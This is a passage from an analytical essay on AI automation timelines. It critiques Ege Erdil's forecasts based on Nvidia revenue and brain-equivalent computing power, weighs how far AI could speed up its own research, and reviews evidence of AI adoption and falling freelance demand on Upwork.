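The previous quarter's $96.2 billion, a rise of 106% according to Fortune, left about 5.5 years from July, which gives the same date. Nvidia has kept to the fast trend that Erdil expected it to fall below. Over the past year it added an average of $59 billion in annualised revenue each quarter, three times the pace he described. Six quarters don't rule out a slowdown, but they are evidence against his reason for more than doubling the estimate. Applying his 30% rule to the latest figures gives a date about five years earlier than his original median.

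If growth continues at the present rate, doubling the $20 trillion target to $40 trillion would add only one year. If growth slows by 30% with each doubling, the same change would add more than six years.

### Why chip revenue may mislead

Customers buy chips before they know what the chips will earn. Hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres, accounted for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*. These purchases reflect how much AI work the companies expect to sell. If they are wrong, Nvidia's revenue could fall even while AI keeps improving, or it could keep rising for several years while AI replaces few workers.

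Prices distort the measure as well. Nvidia's gross margin is 74.8%, so the chips cost Nvidia about a quarter of what customers pay. If competition pushed the margin down to 50%, the same number of chips would bring in half as much revenue. Nvidia's revenue also leaves out other companies' chips, including those Google designs for itself.

The target is based on the assumption that employers would pay as much for AI as they now pay in wages, and that Nvidia would receive all of it. But if many companies sold AI workers, competition would lower the price, and AI could do all remote work for far less than $20 trillion, which would bring the date forward. Revenue could also grow quickly while most occupations change little, because AI companies could earn a great deal from a few kinds of work. Kan and colleagues expect the first trillion dollars of AI revenue to come mainly from the sectors that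 profit most from the best models, rather than from the whole economy.

By Erdil's figures, $20 trillion is also almost a fifth of current world output. No supplier could earn that much unless AI had already transformed the economy. Projecting the last few doublings therefore means assuming the automation that the forecast is meant to predict.

### Computing power and the human brain

Erdil also expects a long wait because of Moravec's paradox. He estimates that computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, about 1,000 times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of online research that OpenAI's Deep Research does. He expects this advantage to keep shrinking as AI moves on to tasks that human brains do efficiently. He thinks that by the time AI can do all remote work, it will need at least as much computing power as the brains of the people it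 replaces.

Erdil estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and that all human brains together perform around 10²⁵. By that measure, Nvidia's data-centre chips matched four million brains at the end of 2024. He projects that 20 years later, computing power will be about ten times the human total, and he considers that point a reasonable default for when AI's work would become more economically important than people's.

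To match every human brain, computing power would have to grow 2,500-fold from its 2024 level, which would take until early 2036 if it doubled every year. Automating remote work would require less. If a tenth of the world's population does remote work for a quarter of the hours in a week, while chips run day and night, the requirement is 40 times smaller, and six doublings would meet it by the end of 2030. The estimate of the brain's computing power is also very uncertain, and a tenfold error would move either date by more than three years.

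Erdil uses revenue to support his comparison. In early 2025, AI companies earned about $10,000 a year per H100 (a widely used Nvidia chip) or equivalent. That was close to world output per person, and it had not risen since ChatGPT appeared, although the models had improved enormously. He concludes that AI was not much more productive than an ordinary worker with the same computing power.

The figure may be better evidence about the market for chips. It amounts to $1.14 an hour, and competition can hold the price of AI near the cost of running it, however valuable the work is to the customer. Companies could also run fewer, faster copies of a model on the most valuable problems, such as chip design or AI research, years before they had enough chips for all remote jobs. Erdil agrees that AI workers have real advantages, since a developer can train a model once and copy it many times, but he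 expects these advantages to matter mostly after AI has automated much of the economy.

A month earlier, Erdil had made a shorter-term forecast based on the brain. Evolution produced the brain's learning method with at most 10⁴⁵ operations, and he assumed that people had so far used up to 10³⁰ searching for a comparable one. If success is equally likely at each of the 15 orders of magnitude in between, a thousandfold increase in the operations used by 2030 would cover three of them and give a 20% chance of human-level AI. He halved this to 10% to allow for errors in the model, then added that more computing power could make up for a worse learning method, which would raise the chance again. His long median is therefore compatible with a substantial chance that human-level AI arrives early.

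### Acceleration from software alone

Erdil gives three reasons to doubt that AI could improve its own software so quickly that neither Nvidia's sales nor the number of chips would limit it much. First, he thinks a researcher's job is about as messy as other remote work, so AI is unlikely to automate it much earlier. Second, research needs experiments and data, which more thinking can't replace. Third, many improvements in AI methods only work at large scale, so they would run out if computing power stopped growing. Gundlach and colleagues' finding that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale fits this third reason.

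The ten-task job shows how strong the second limit could be. If 30% of a research project consists of waiting for experiments, an AI that did everything else instantly would make the project only 3.3 times as fast. A tenfold acceleration is possible only if waiting takes less than a tenth of the time. AI researchers might ease this limit by designing smaller experiments or learning more from each result. Extra thinking would probably help too, since it would be something of a coincidence if laboratories today already had almost exactly as many researchers as their chips could support.

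METR's estimate that AI has nearly doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic is evidence against the first of Erdil's reasons, since AI has not automated most other remote work. But this speedup is far less than tenfold, and Anthropic's computing power was growing at the same time.

Erdil calls his arguments "not very strong". He gives about a 10% chance that, at some point within a decade, AI methods will improve ten times as fast for at least a few months while the stock of chips no more than doubles. He finds it more plausible that AI will first automate much of the economy, and that the extra output will then speed up AI progress by paying for more chips, data and research. This would come too late to make the automation of remote work happen much sooner.

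### Adoption and economic effects so far

People use AI for much less work than it can do. Somerstep and colleagues matched about 790,000 work-related ChatGPT conversations to the tasks in O\*NET. People used ChatGPT for at least three-quarters of the tasks in only 0.4% of occupations. An earlier study of Anthropic's users put the share at 4%. Many of the ChatGPT conversations were with old models such as GPT-3.5, so people probably use AI for a larger share of their tasks now.

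The same researchers tested a newer model, Kimi K2.5, on almost 5,000 workplace scenarios in nine occupations. It correctly carried out about 60% of the required steps with software tools, and it could complete a larger share of the scenarios than would be expected from actual use. But a language model wrote the scenarios and graded the results, so the comparison is rough.

Freelance work has changed faster than most employment, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer can stop posting jobs. SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026) describes a study by Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of 2.26 million Upwork contracts from January 2021 to March 2026. Demand fell by about 7% in the categories most exposed to language models. Freelancers' education, ratings and experience also predicted who got hired less well than before, while their hourly rates predicted it better.

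Counts of job postings show larger falls. In 2025, postings on Upwork fell by 32% for writing, 27% for IT and networking, and 20% for translation, according to Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026). In the first half of 2026, entry-level postings fell by 29.3% and the whole market by 19.1%, so entry-level work shrank by about 13% relative to the market. AI may not have caused the entire decline, but Upwork's management has said AI is hurting contracts worth $500 or less.

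These falls are surprisingly large for a technology that completes 16% of freelance projects to a professional standard, probably because clients don't always want that standard. Someone who would have paid $50 for a poster may accept a worse one that costs almost nothing, even though it would count as a failure on the Remote Labor Index. Demand for freelancers can therefore fall well before AI can match the quality of their work.

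New demand has offset some of the loss. Upwork's contracts for generative AI and creative production rose by 90% in a year while the average payment fell by 13%, so total spending on them grew by about 65%. *Work at the Frontier*, a joint study by OpenAI and Upwork, finds larger budgets and more hours in AI-related projects. Both companies benefit if people believe AI creates work, but Huxiu also reports a split between basic AI jobs, where income fell by 28%, and work for experienced people. One marketing consultant used AI to take on twice as many clients and raised her hourly rate by 20%.

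Gains like hers are hard to see in national figures. Epoch AI noted in February 2026 that AI's economic effects were still muted, even though models had matched experts on GDPval. If AI doubles a worker's speed on half of the tasks in a job, output rises by a third. If one worker in twenty makes that gain, output across the economy rises by less than 2%. A rise that small is easy to mistake for ordinary variation if it takes several years to appear. Weak productivity figures therefore show that AI has not yet automated most work, but they can't show that it is far from doing so.
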